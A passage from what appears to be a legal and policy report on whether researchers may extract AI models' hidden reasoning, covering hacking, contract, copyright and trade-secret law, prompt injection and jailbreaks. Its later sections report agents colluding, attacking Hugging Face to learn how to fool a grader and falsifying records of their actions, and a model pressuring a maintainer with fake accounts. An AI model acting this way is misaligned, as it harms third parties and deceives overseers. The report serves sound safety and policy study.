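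In November of that year, hiQ lost most of what it had gained when the trial court ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and by having contractors create fake accounts. *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ’s CFAA Wins Don’t Mean It Can* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court rejected two defenses. hiQ argued that the agreement was ambiguous, because LinkedIn warned members that others might copy their public data. It also argued that the terms were so broad that every visitor broke them, which let LinkedIn pick whom to punish.

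hiQ did keep two defenses. A jury could still have found that LinkedIn had given up its right to object, or had led hiQ to rely on its apparent tolerance. Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping, but in Mixed Ruling*, accordingly describes a split result in which the court mostly refused to decide the main claims without a trial.

In December, the two companies agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ instead of going to trial. The judgment covered both a CFAA violation and breach of contract, according to the National Law Review's *LinkedIn’s Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*. By then, LinkedIn had alleged that hiQ used fake accounts to log in and reach password-protected information. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) notes that these conclusions set no precedent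 because the parties agreed to them and no court made them.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors how to apply the narrower law. Under the policy, section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for prosecutors, they should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The definition of such research, which comes from a 2021 recommendation by the head of the US Copyright Office, requires that the person accessed the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, took care to avoid harm, and aimed primarily to improve security or safety.

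The policy also protects people who are not security researchers. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the general public. A charge requires that code or configuration divide the computer into separate areas, and that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

Other parts of the policy are less favorable to researchers. The department says that technology meant to keep people out, "however unsuccessfully", can help prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorized. A clear written order to stop also counts as withdrawing permission from then on, if the person receives and understands it.

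The policy guides federal prosecutors and explicitly creates no rights that a defendant could enforce in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce state laws, including a California law very similar to the CFAA. It also does not affect lawsuits by companies, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* explains. The Justice Department could change the policy without Congress's approval.

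The May 2022 text was still in the manual in May 2026. It does not mention AI, and it is unclear whether prosecutors have ever applied it to AI research, because a decision not to charge someone usually leaves no public record.

The definition fits some kinds of AI research better than others. A researcher who tests whether outsiders can get past the protection around hidden reasoning is looking for a security flaw. If the researcher then reads the text to find out whether the model deceives its users, the access has a second purpose and may not meet the requirement that it be "solely" for security research. A prosecutor could well decline such a case anyway, since the harm caused by the access is also a factor under the policy, but the researcher would be relying on the prosecutor's judgment.

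### Whether a prompt can be a break-in

In their 2024 paper *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar examine prompt injection, which they define broadly enough to include most jailbreaks. They conclude that there is a reasonable but not conclusive case that it violates the CFAA, even when someone does it to test a model's security. They do not discuss hidden reasoning. Their closest examples are private training data and the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company adds to each conversation and usually hides from the user.

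Some passages in *Van Buren* describe exceeding access as entering a forbidden area, but it is hard to decide what the separate "areas" of a language model are. A researcher who types a clever request uses the same text box as every other customer, and the model produces the secret in response. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing something, which may be wrong but isn't breaking in.

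Other passages describe obtaining information located in an off-limits area. Under that reading, a researcher could be liable for obtaining information from an area the company had closed, even without entering it.

An article in Lawfare argues that prompt injection is illegal, by comparing it to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker retrieves private records by typing database commands into an ordinary website field, such as a search box. As with prompt injection, the attacker uses the same box as everyone else. Kerr supports a narrow law but still considers SQL injection unauthorized. According to *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, he reasons that it violates shared norms about the proper way to reach information on a server.

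The comparison is probably stronger for hidden reasoning than for an ordinary jailbreak. A model that writes bomb instructions composes new text, whereas hidden reasoning already exists and the company has deliberately kept it from the user. But a model's refusal does not check who is asking, so if courts require a gate that checks credentials, as Kerr prefers, a refusal looks more like a speed bump.

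The rest of the CFAA is less of a threat to researchers who only read information. One provision punishes people who damage a computer, but Albert and colleagues find that courts generally don't treat disclosure of information as damage. A company that sues would also have to show a loss. The law's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offense, so engineers' time might count, but the Supreme Court has suggested that only technological harms qualify. A company would then find it hard to sue over a lost competitive advantage.

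A researcher might also argue that punishing someone for writing an English sentence violates free speech, though the nearest precedent is weak. In 2008, Boston's transit authority tried to use the CFAA's damage provision against students who planned a talk about riding the subway for free. At a hearing, the judge doubted that the law covered speech to an audience, but the case settled without a written opinion on the point.

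### The 2026 ruling on AI agents

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied the CFAA to an AI product in Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose browser includes an agent that can shop for its users. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site and tried to block it. Perplexity got around the block by leaving out the text that identified the browser. A trial court ordered Perplexity to stop.

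The appeals court lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court treated the user as the person who accesses a site through an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

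The ruling helps people who build tools for studying models, since someone else's use of a tool may not count as the builder's own access, but it doesn't help researchers who run the tools. It was also about who accesses a computer, so it doesn't settle whether a prompt can exceed the access a person already has.

Intent matters as well. Techdirt reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have violated the CFAA when their agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, partly because no human decided to break in. A researcher in case C does make that kind of decision. Good intentions don't change this, because courts ask whether the person meant to access the computer, and generally not why.

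### What contract law adds

A company that sues for breach of contract must show that the user accepted the terms and broke them, but it does not need to identify an access barrier. Goldman, a law professor, concludes from hiQ's defeat that a researcher or business must win on every legal theory, while the company suing them needs to win on only one.

The company may never go to court. It can close the researcher's account instead, which also changes the researcher's position under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit has held that a person can violate the law by continuing to use a computer after its owner explicitly withdraws permission. A researcher who opens a new account under another name after a ban therefore faces much more legal risk than one who only broke the terms. OpenAI's 2024 warning emails are harder to classify because they told users to stop a particular activity but did not yet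 take away their access.

Contract damages normally compensate a company for what it lost. If a researcher reads a few hundred pieces of reasoning and deletes them, that loss is probably small. It could be much larger if the researcher publishes a working method and copiers use it, though the company would have to show that the publication caused its losses. The $500,000 judgment against hiQ is a poor guide to either case, because hiQ copied profiles as a business and was already insolvent.

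hiQ also got into trouble for losing evidence. It stopped paying for its cloud storage, and the provider deleted data that mattered to the case. The court decided that hiQ had been negligent and allowed the jury to hold this against it. Researchers in case C intend to delete what they extract, but if a company has already threatened to sue, that could look like destroying evidence. A safe harbor that requires deletion should say what to do then.

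OpenAI's terms require arbitration for most disputes with individual American users. Arbitrators usually decide in private and create no precedent, so even if a researcher wins, the law may remain as unclear as before.

Public interest is a weak defense to a contract claim. Earlier in the hiQ case, the Ninth Circuit had warned that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies". The trial court did not discuss that concern when it enforced the contract. The guest author on Goldman's blog had expected it to, but notes that courts rarely invalidate contracts on public-policy grounds. The argument would presumably be harder for a researcher who wants text that OpenAI shows to nobody, since the data hiQ wanted was already public.

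The public interest can matter more when a company asks for a preliminary injunction, because the court must consider whether the order would serve the public. A safety researcher might persuade a judge not to block publication of a study while the case continues, but still lose in the end.

### Applying the law to the four cases

Case C needs more than one answer, because its legal risk depends on how the researcher gets the text.

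| Conduct | Federal hacking law | How settled this is | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: asking a model to explain itself | No violation | Close to settled | Usually no breach |
| Case B: studying summaries, length and timing | No violation | Follows closely from *Van Buren* | Depends on the terms and how the researcher collects data |
| Case C: persuading the model to repeat its reasoning | Unclear | Scholars disagree | Breach of OpenAI's terms |
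| Case C: decrypting a block on the researcher's own computer | Probably no violation | Inference | Breach of OpenAI's terms |
| Case C: breaking into the company's servers to read the text | Violation | Settled in principle | Breach |
| Case D: extracting in bulk to train a rival | Depends on the method, with more risk after a ban | Partly settled | Breach |

In case B, the provider has chosen to release the summaries and token counts, so the researcher is authorized to access them. A researcher who breaks the terms by running thousands of automated tests might lose the account, but should not be guilty of a federal crime for doing so. If OpenAI sued over such a study, the researcher would have a better ambiguity argument than hiQ had, because the wording of OpenAI's policy on testing conflicts.

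In the second kind of case C, the customer's software already holds the encrypted reasoning. The CFAA is about getting into computers, and someone who decrypts a file on their own machine doesn't enter anyone else's. But if the researcher sends the block back to the company and uses a trick to make its servers reveal the contents, the legal question is the same as for a prompt. The researcher's position is weaker if the trick defeats a check on which account owns the block, because that check resembles a password gate. Decryption also raises a separate copyright problem.

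A researcher who lies to the model, for instance by pretending to be one of the company's engineers to extract its reasoning, may also have to worry about fraud laws. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) includes people who feed false information to AI models among the researchers these laws might affect. Deceiving a model to learn how it behaves seems far from ordinary fraud, but a promise that covered only the CFAA would not settle whether fraud laws apply.

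In case D, the competitor can't rely on the Justice Department's protection for good-faith research, and prosecutors must weigh a case's effect on national and economic interests. But whether access was authorized doesn't depend on how much text a person takes. If a safety researcher who succeeds once in persuading a model to repeat its reasoning is hacking, then so is a rival that does it a million times through its own accounts. Otherwise neither is hacking, though the rival may break other laws.

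## Whether copyright and trade-secret law reach this research

A researcher who decrypts hidden reasoning on their own computer probably does not break federal hacking law. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, probably doesn't apply to most hidden reasoning either, because American copyright covers only works by human authors. Where it does apply, a researcher could violate it without copying anything. Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author, but it poses a greater risk to companies that extract reasoning in bulk than to researchers who read a little of it.

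### What section 1201 bans

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to protect digital films, music and books from piracy. It bans breaking the digital locks on these works, even if no copying follows. A law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), explains that copyright law governs what someone does with a work, while the DMCA can also make them liable for circumventing a measure that controls access to it. A person can therefore break the law by decrypting a film they bought, even if they only watch it.

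The statute defines circumvention as descrambling a scrambled work, decrypting an encrypted one, or otherwise avoiding or disabling a technical measure without the copyright owner's authority. The measure must also "effectively" control access, meaning that people ordinarily need to apply information or a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password meets that test, and so would the encryption on a block of reasoning if the reasoning were a copyrighted work.

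Courts disagree about whether the circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that it need not be, so a researcher sued in California could not escape liability merely by showing that they read the text without copying it.

A company that wins can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every decrypted block separately, a researcher who read 300 blocks could owe between $60,000 and $750,000. A judge may reduce the award for someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which should exclude most safety researchers in case C but could include a company that extracts reasoning in bulk, as in case D.

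Section 1201 also bans supplying tools made mainly for circumvention. A researcher who posts a working decryption program therefore takes a bigger risk than one who describes the flaw in a paper.

### The Felten dispute and the exceptions for research

Researchers learned early on that the DMCA could interfere with publication. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to defeat the watermarks it was considering for digital songs. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded. They gave up the prize money because accepting it would have meant keeping their methods secret. When they prepared to present a paper at a workshop in April 2001, Felten received a letter warning that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA, and the team withdrew the paper.

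In June the team asked a federal court to rule that it could publish. The music industry replied that it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper at another conference in August. The court dismissed the case that November without deciding whether the DMCA applied to the paper. The letter had delayed publication by about four months. An AI company could delay a study of hidden reasoning in the same way, even if it would lose in court.

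The DMCA already contained narrow exceptions for research. One covers encryption research by someone who lawfully obtained an encrypted work and needs to break the encryption to study its flaws. That person must first make a good-faith effort to get permission and must not break any other law. Another covers security testing, but only with permission from the computer's owner or operator.

The encryption exception might help a researcher who studies how a company encrypts its reasoning blocks, since the blocks are already on the researcher's computer. It fits less well if the researcher is studying whether the model lies, because that question isn't about encryption.

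### The security-research exemption

Congress also allowed the Librarian of Congress to grant temporary exemptions every three years for certain uses of certain classes of works. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Applicants have to show that the ban on circumvention is hindering lawful uses of those works or probably will. These exemptions cover only the act of circumvention, so they can't protect someone who distributes a tool for circumvention.

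In 2015, after a request from Felten and other researchers, the Librarian of Congress exempted good-faith security research on cars, consumer devices and some medical implants. Most of the exemption took effect a year later. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled setting and obey all other laws. In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of devices.

The condition about other laws lasted until 2021. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) explains that J. Alex Halderman and others wanted the condition removed because researchers who were unsure how the hacking law applied could not be sure the copyright exemption covered them. The revised exemption no longer depends on obeying other laws, though researchers can still be liable under them.

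The exemption will probably continue past 2027. In September 2026, disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed four petitions to renew it. The next month, the Register announced plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

The exemption still fits case C badly because it covers computer programs, whereas hidden reasoning is text. It also requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, and a researcher who gets past the safeguards on OpenAI's servers has neither.

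### Green v. Department of Justice

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who has since studied encrypted reasoning, argued that researchers shouldn't have to ask the government for exemptions. In 2016, Green and the engineer Andrew Huang sued the Justice Department, claiming that section 1201 violated their right to free speech. Green wanted to investigate the security of devices and publish a book about the work. Huang wanted to distribute a device that would let people edit encrypted video, along with its code.

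In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to block the government from enforcing section 1201 against Green and Huang while their case continued. Green had little to fear, because the government had conceded that the book Green described would not be illegal. Huang's claim failed because the court thought the law targeted what his code did, not any idea it expressed. In August 2024, the same court rejected their broader challenge, finding they had not shown that section 1201 restricts enough protected speech to justify striking down the whole law, or that its system of exemptions amounts to licensing speech.

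The result is mildly encouraging for researchers who want to publish a paper about extracting hidden reasoning. But the government's concession was about one academic book, and it does not bind an AI company that decides to sue.

### The 2024 request for an AI research exemption

Two months later, the Register of Copyrights recommended against the first request for an exemption for AI research, for reasons given in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Jonathan Weiss had requested an exemption for bypassing access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy wanted it to cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics that included Klyman and Longpre supported them.

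Supporters said researchers faced three technical barriers: account requirements, limits on how fast they could send requests, and guardrails that block unwanted output. They also said fear of lawsuits and account suspensions discouraged research. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the many signatures on the academics' open letter showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect".

The opponents were an association of app developers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. No major AI developer was among them. They objected that the exemption was too broad and could cover disc players with AI features. They also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot waive.

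The chief of the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, went further and supported an exemption.

The Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the request because section 1201 did not seem to be preventing the research. Supporters had described researchers who opened new accounts after a ban. Most trial courts have held that someone who logs in with valid credentials hasn't circumvented anything, even without permission to use them. Limits on request speed do not require a key or password, and researchers can usually comply with them by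 waiting.

Guardrails also failed the test, because a near-infinite variety of ordinary prompts gets through them and they therefore require nothing in particular from a user who wants access. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, which suggested to the Register that a successful jailbreak does not bypass or disable the guardrail in the legal sense.

There was also little evidence of harm. In one study, researchers limited their tests of Baidu's Ernie chatbot because they risked losing their accounts, but they did not mention section 1201. An artist whom Midjourney banned opened two more accounts and finished the project. Supporters did not identify anyone who had abandoned a study because of section 1201. The Register worried that an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar work outside it was illegal.

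That is a reasonable reading of the record, although studies that researchers decided not to start are hard to document. The Felten dispute shows that a researcher can lose months to a legal threat even if no court ever rules on it. But the Register is right that an exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts.

Unlike the Register, NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to obtain a model's hidden system prompt would be circumvention, because the company had trained the model not to reveal it. Models also learn to withhold their hidden reasoning. If NTIA is right, persuading a model to repeat that reasoning could count as circumvention, though on the Register's view it probably would not.

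The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted the Register's recommendation in full. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the decision to deny an exemption for AI security research was not a statement about the policy behind that research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). HackerOne, which supported the exemption, concludes in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling reduced researchers' legal risk but gave them less protection than they had asked for.

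The refusal is much less reassuring about decryption. Supporters had not asked about it, and the statute lists decrypting an encrypted work as an example of circumvention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the Register's reasoning on common testing techniques but warns that the law probably still bars breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security.

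Researchers had until August 24, 2026 to request new exemptions for 2027. The Copyright Office has sorted the requests, including the disputed one on medical devices, into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7. The office's overview of the process does not list the classes, so it is unclear from that page whether anyone has again requested an exemption for AI research.

A new request could answer part of the Register's objection by citing encrypted reasoning, since encryption is plainly a technical barrier. But the applicants would have to explain what copyrighted work the encryption protects.

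### Whether hidden reasoning is a copyrighted work

Section 1201 applies only if the access control protects a copyrighted work. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes a 2023 ruling that copyright requires a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the ruling in 2025, saying that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". No person chooses the words of a model's hidden reasoning. The user supplies only a question, and the company engineers who trained the model have usually never seen the text.

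A company might reply that the reasoning often contains text written by people, which may include the user's question, a passage from a document the user supplied, or lines from a book in the training data. Two recent cases about SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results, suggest how courts might treat such a mixture of human and model-written text.

Google accused SerpApi of circumventing SearchGuard, a system meant to keep automated programs out of Google's search results. According to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*, a California court dismissed the claims in July 2026. The court held that section 1201 did not apply to results with no copyrighted content. For results that did contain copyrighted material, such as licensed images, it found that Google had failed to show that the copyright owners had given it authority to control access to their works. Search Engine Roundtable's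 *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026) reports that the judge gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint. Google did so, and SerpApi (2026) asked the court in August to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that Google still had not plausibly alleged any such authority.

Reddit did better against SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity when another trial court let most of its DMCA claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The court found that excerpts of a few sentences from users' posts could be creative enough for copyright. It also found that copyright owners did not have to approve SearchGuard specifically, as long as they had broadly authorized measures to control access. Anyone injured by circumvention may sue, the court held, even if they don't own the copyright.

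These are early rulings on whether the lawsuits could go ahead, and neither was about AI reasoning. Jenner & Block's *Google’s Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201’s Expansive Reach* notes that courts have long disagreed about basic questions, including who can sue and what counts as circumvention. Even so, the Reddit ruling gives AI companies a plausible argument that a few quoted sentences in a long piece of reasoning might be enough to bring all of it under section 1201.

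The argument is weaker when the model quotes a prompt the researcher wrote, because the researcher owns any copyright in it and would hardly need the AI company's permission to read it. If the model quotes a novel, the company would have to show that the novelist had authorized it to control access. That may be difficult, since many authors are suing AI companies for using their books.

Companies have a better claim to text their own employees wrote. In 2024, OpenAI described a method that trains models to recall the company's written safety rules while they reason. An encrypted reasoning block that quotes those rules at length could contain a copyrighted work that OpenAI owns, and OpenAI has authorized the encryption. A researcher can't tell whether a block contains such a passage before decrypting it.

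The company could also argue that the protected work is its software. The Register accepted that copyright probably covers some of the programs in an AI system, but found it unclear whether users get access to them. Someone who decrypts a block of reasoning reads the software's output but gets none of its code. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that the copyright status of AI-written code is uncertain, which adds a difficulty for a company that writes much of its software with AI.

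In case C, section 1201 is a real but modest risk if the researcher decrypts the text, and a smaller one if they get the model to repeat it. Case D carries more risk because a collection of millions of blocks will almost certainly include some copyrighted passages. Those passages would give companies only accidental protection from copying, and most of the reasoning they want to guard would still have no copyright. Congress could change that by giving AI-written text some form of protection, which would also make section 1201 a much greater risk for researchers.

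### When extraction takes a trade secret

Law360 reports that businesses unsure about copyright are relying more on trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. It can qualify even if no person wrote it. The owner can sue a person who acquires it by "improper means", such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation, and often anyone who knowingly uses or publishes it afterwards.

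Large amounts of hidden reasoning could well qualify as a trade secret. AI companies encrypt it, train their models not to reveal it and forbid customers to extract it. OpenAI's comparison of two student models suggests that exact reasoning in large amounts has value to a competitor. It is less clear that a rival would value a model's reasoning about 300 questions that a safety researcher made up.

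The statute expressly allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully obtained product was made. For example, competitors may take apart a machine they bought to learn its secret design. A researcher who decrypts a block that the company sent to their computer could argue that they did much the same thing.

A contract can forbid reverse engineering, and a customer who does it may have to pay damages for breach. It is less clear that the breach makes the method improper under trade-secret law. The statute lists breaking "a duty to maintain secrecy" as improper, but a customer who agreed not to look for a secret never received it in confidence. In a 2003 dispute over DVD encryption, one justice of California's Supreme Court wrote in a separate opinion that a company could not use a consumer form contract to turn reverse engineering into an improper means. Because the opinion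 was separate, it did not settle the question.

The amount someone takes can also matter under trade-secret law. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company let the public look up life insurance quotes on its website, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. The federal appeals court for the southeastern United States held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. By the same reasoning, a court could find bulk extraction of hidden reasoning improper without finding the same of a researcher who read a small sample. Fake accounts make case D worse because they involve misrepresentation.

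Publishing increases the researcher's legal risk. Quoting a few alarming sentences would reveal little that a competitor could use, but if the researcher obtained the text improperly, the company could ask a court to stop publication. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who found evidence that a company had lied to regulators could use that protection. It doesn't cover publishing a paper, however, and evidence that a model deceives its users may not show that anyone broke the law.

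### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

One lawsuit has raised the question of whether extracting hidden text from a chatbot can amount to trade-secret theft. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. It accused one of Pathway's founders of gaining access with a health professional's identification number and then extracting the system prompt through prompt injection. OpenEvidence's claims included trade-secret theft, computer hacking, breach of contract and violation of section 1201.

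The alleged use of someone else's identification number makes this an easier case for OpenEvidence than case C would be for an AI company. If a court found the access improper on that basis, it might not need to decide whether a clever prompt is lawful reverse engineering. A system prompt is also easier to treat as a secret than a model's reasoning is. People usually write it, it changes little between conversations, and a competitor that obtains it can use it immediately. A model produces new reasoning each time, and much of the value of that reasoning comes from having a large quantity of it.

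The court had not ruled on any of these points by August 2025, when Doximity, another medical technology company in a legal fight with OpenEvidence, announced it was buying Pathway. The complaint is therefore useful mainly as a list of claims a company might bring over extracted text.

### Bills against model extraction

Some members of Congress want a law aimed directly at distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make reasoning less useful for copying, notes that recent proposals explicitly target the extraction of capabilities from closed AI models. Such a law could close the gap in copyright protection for companies facing case D.

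Its effect on safety researchers would depend largely on how it defined extraction. If it covered only large-scale copying to train a competing model, the researcher in case C would not need an exemption. If it banned any attempt to get around the safeguards on hidden reasoning, as OpenAI's policy does, that researcher's breach of contract would also violate federal law.

An exemption for "security research" might not fix that, because a model that misleads its users may not have a security flaw. To protect case C, lawmakers would have to say that the exemption also covers research into a model's behavior.

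## Whether the bans hinder safety scrutiny

Raw reasoning has helped investigators work out what information AI agents had and what goals they were pursuing when they misbehaved, which was often unclear from their actions. There is much less evidence that AI companies' terms keep researchers from making such discoveries. The bans hinder scrutiny only if the hidden text contains evidence that people can't get another way and the terms are what keep them from finding it. Encryption could also keep them from finding it, even if the terms didn't exist.

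### What METR found in the agents' reasoning

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its public report on the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning.

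With both kinds of evidence about the same events, it is possible to compare roughly what each one showed.

| Question | Actions and messages | What the reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | The course of the attack and who took part | Mostly detail |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Shared plans and assignments | Individual agents' motives |
| Did they know it was out of bounds? | A few objections, such as a veto on emailing a dataset's owner | Plain statements that nobody had authorized it |
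| Did they think of alerting a person? | No agent alerted anyone | Three to six agents considered it |
| Is the record of their actions genuine? | Odd outputs that a reader could easily miss | Agents' comments on fakes that had worked |

Someone who saw only the agents' actions could easily mistake the attack for an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. METR used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all of them wanted information about the program that would grade their work, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60%. Roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but if they are right, guarding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack, because most of the agents wanted to learn how to fool the grader.

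The reasoning is also the best evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognized that the attack was outside its task but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Without these statements, a company could plausibly say that its agents had misunderstood their instructions.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, having learned to make it show one command while the computer ran another. METR found only small tests of this trick, and the preparatory steps were still visible. But an investigator who trusts the record could miss a more ambitious fake, so an agent's private comment that a fake has worked is a useful warning. The agents did not seem inclined to doctor their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI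 tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning.

METR's inquiry probably understates how much reading an agent's reasoning adds in an ordinary case. The agents in the inquiry wrote to each other constantly, so their messages revealed many of their plans, but an agent working alone leaves no such messages.

METR did not test whether summaries would have been enough. The most revealing remarks were a few words long, in transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens, so a summary could easily have left them out. But a summary might have picked up a motive that an agent mentioned repeatedly.

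The transcripts were so large that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, with about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. Sol also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled METR without anyone noticing. Readers of the public report also have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others.

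The inquiry is strong evidence that someone outside the company should read raw reasoning after a serious incident, but weak evidence for a right to extract that reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that no customer could use, so the researcher in case C, who extracts reasoning from their own sessions, could not have obtained any of the agents' transcripts. METR could read them only because OpenAI invited it to.

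### When a model's stated reasons are wrong

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

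Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Yet it also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake. The researchers found the contradiction by comparing its reasoning with its actions and its answers to plain questions. Asking a model to explain itself is case A, which needs no extraction, and here the answers provided evidence that was missing from the reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behavior seriously even when a model's reasoning includes the claim that nobody real is involved.

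A chain of thought can warn of a model's bad behavior even if it explains that behavior poorly. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation that produced the answer, from monitorable reasoning, which helps somebody catch bad behavior. Mythos 5's excuses may not have been the real cause of its attacks, but a monitor could still have noticed that it was planning one. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise treats the chain of thought as useful to monitor, while accepting that it does not represent all of a model's computation.

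This limits what a researcher in case C could prove. A passage in which a model plans to mislead its user is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model is honest.

### How much models can leave out

Earlier in 2026, there was good reason to think that models could not easily hide things in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were failing but kept failing anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised these rates only slightly.

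OpenAI warned that this test was a stand-in for its real question, whether a model with bad aims could hide them. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which studies the same kind of test, argues that low scores can give people unwarranted confidence.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its safety report on the model found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In one test, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The Stack reports that AISI's independent review also found the model more opaque than its predecessors.

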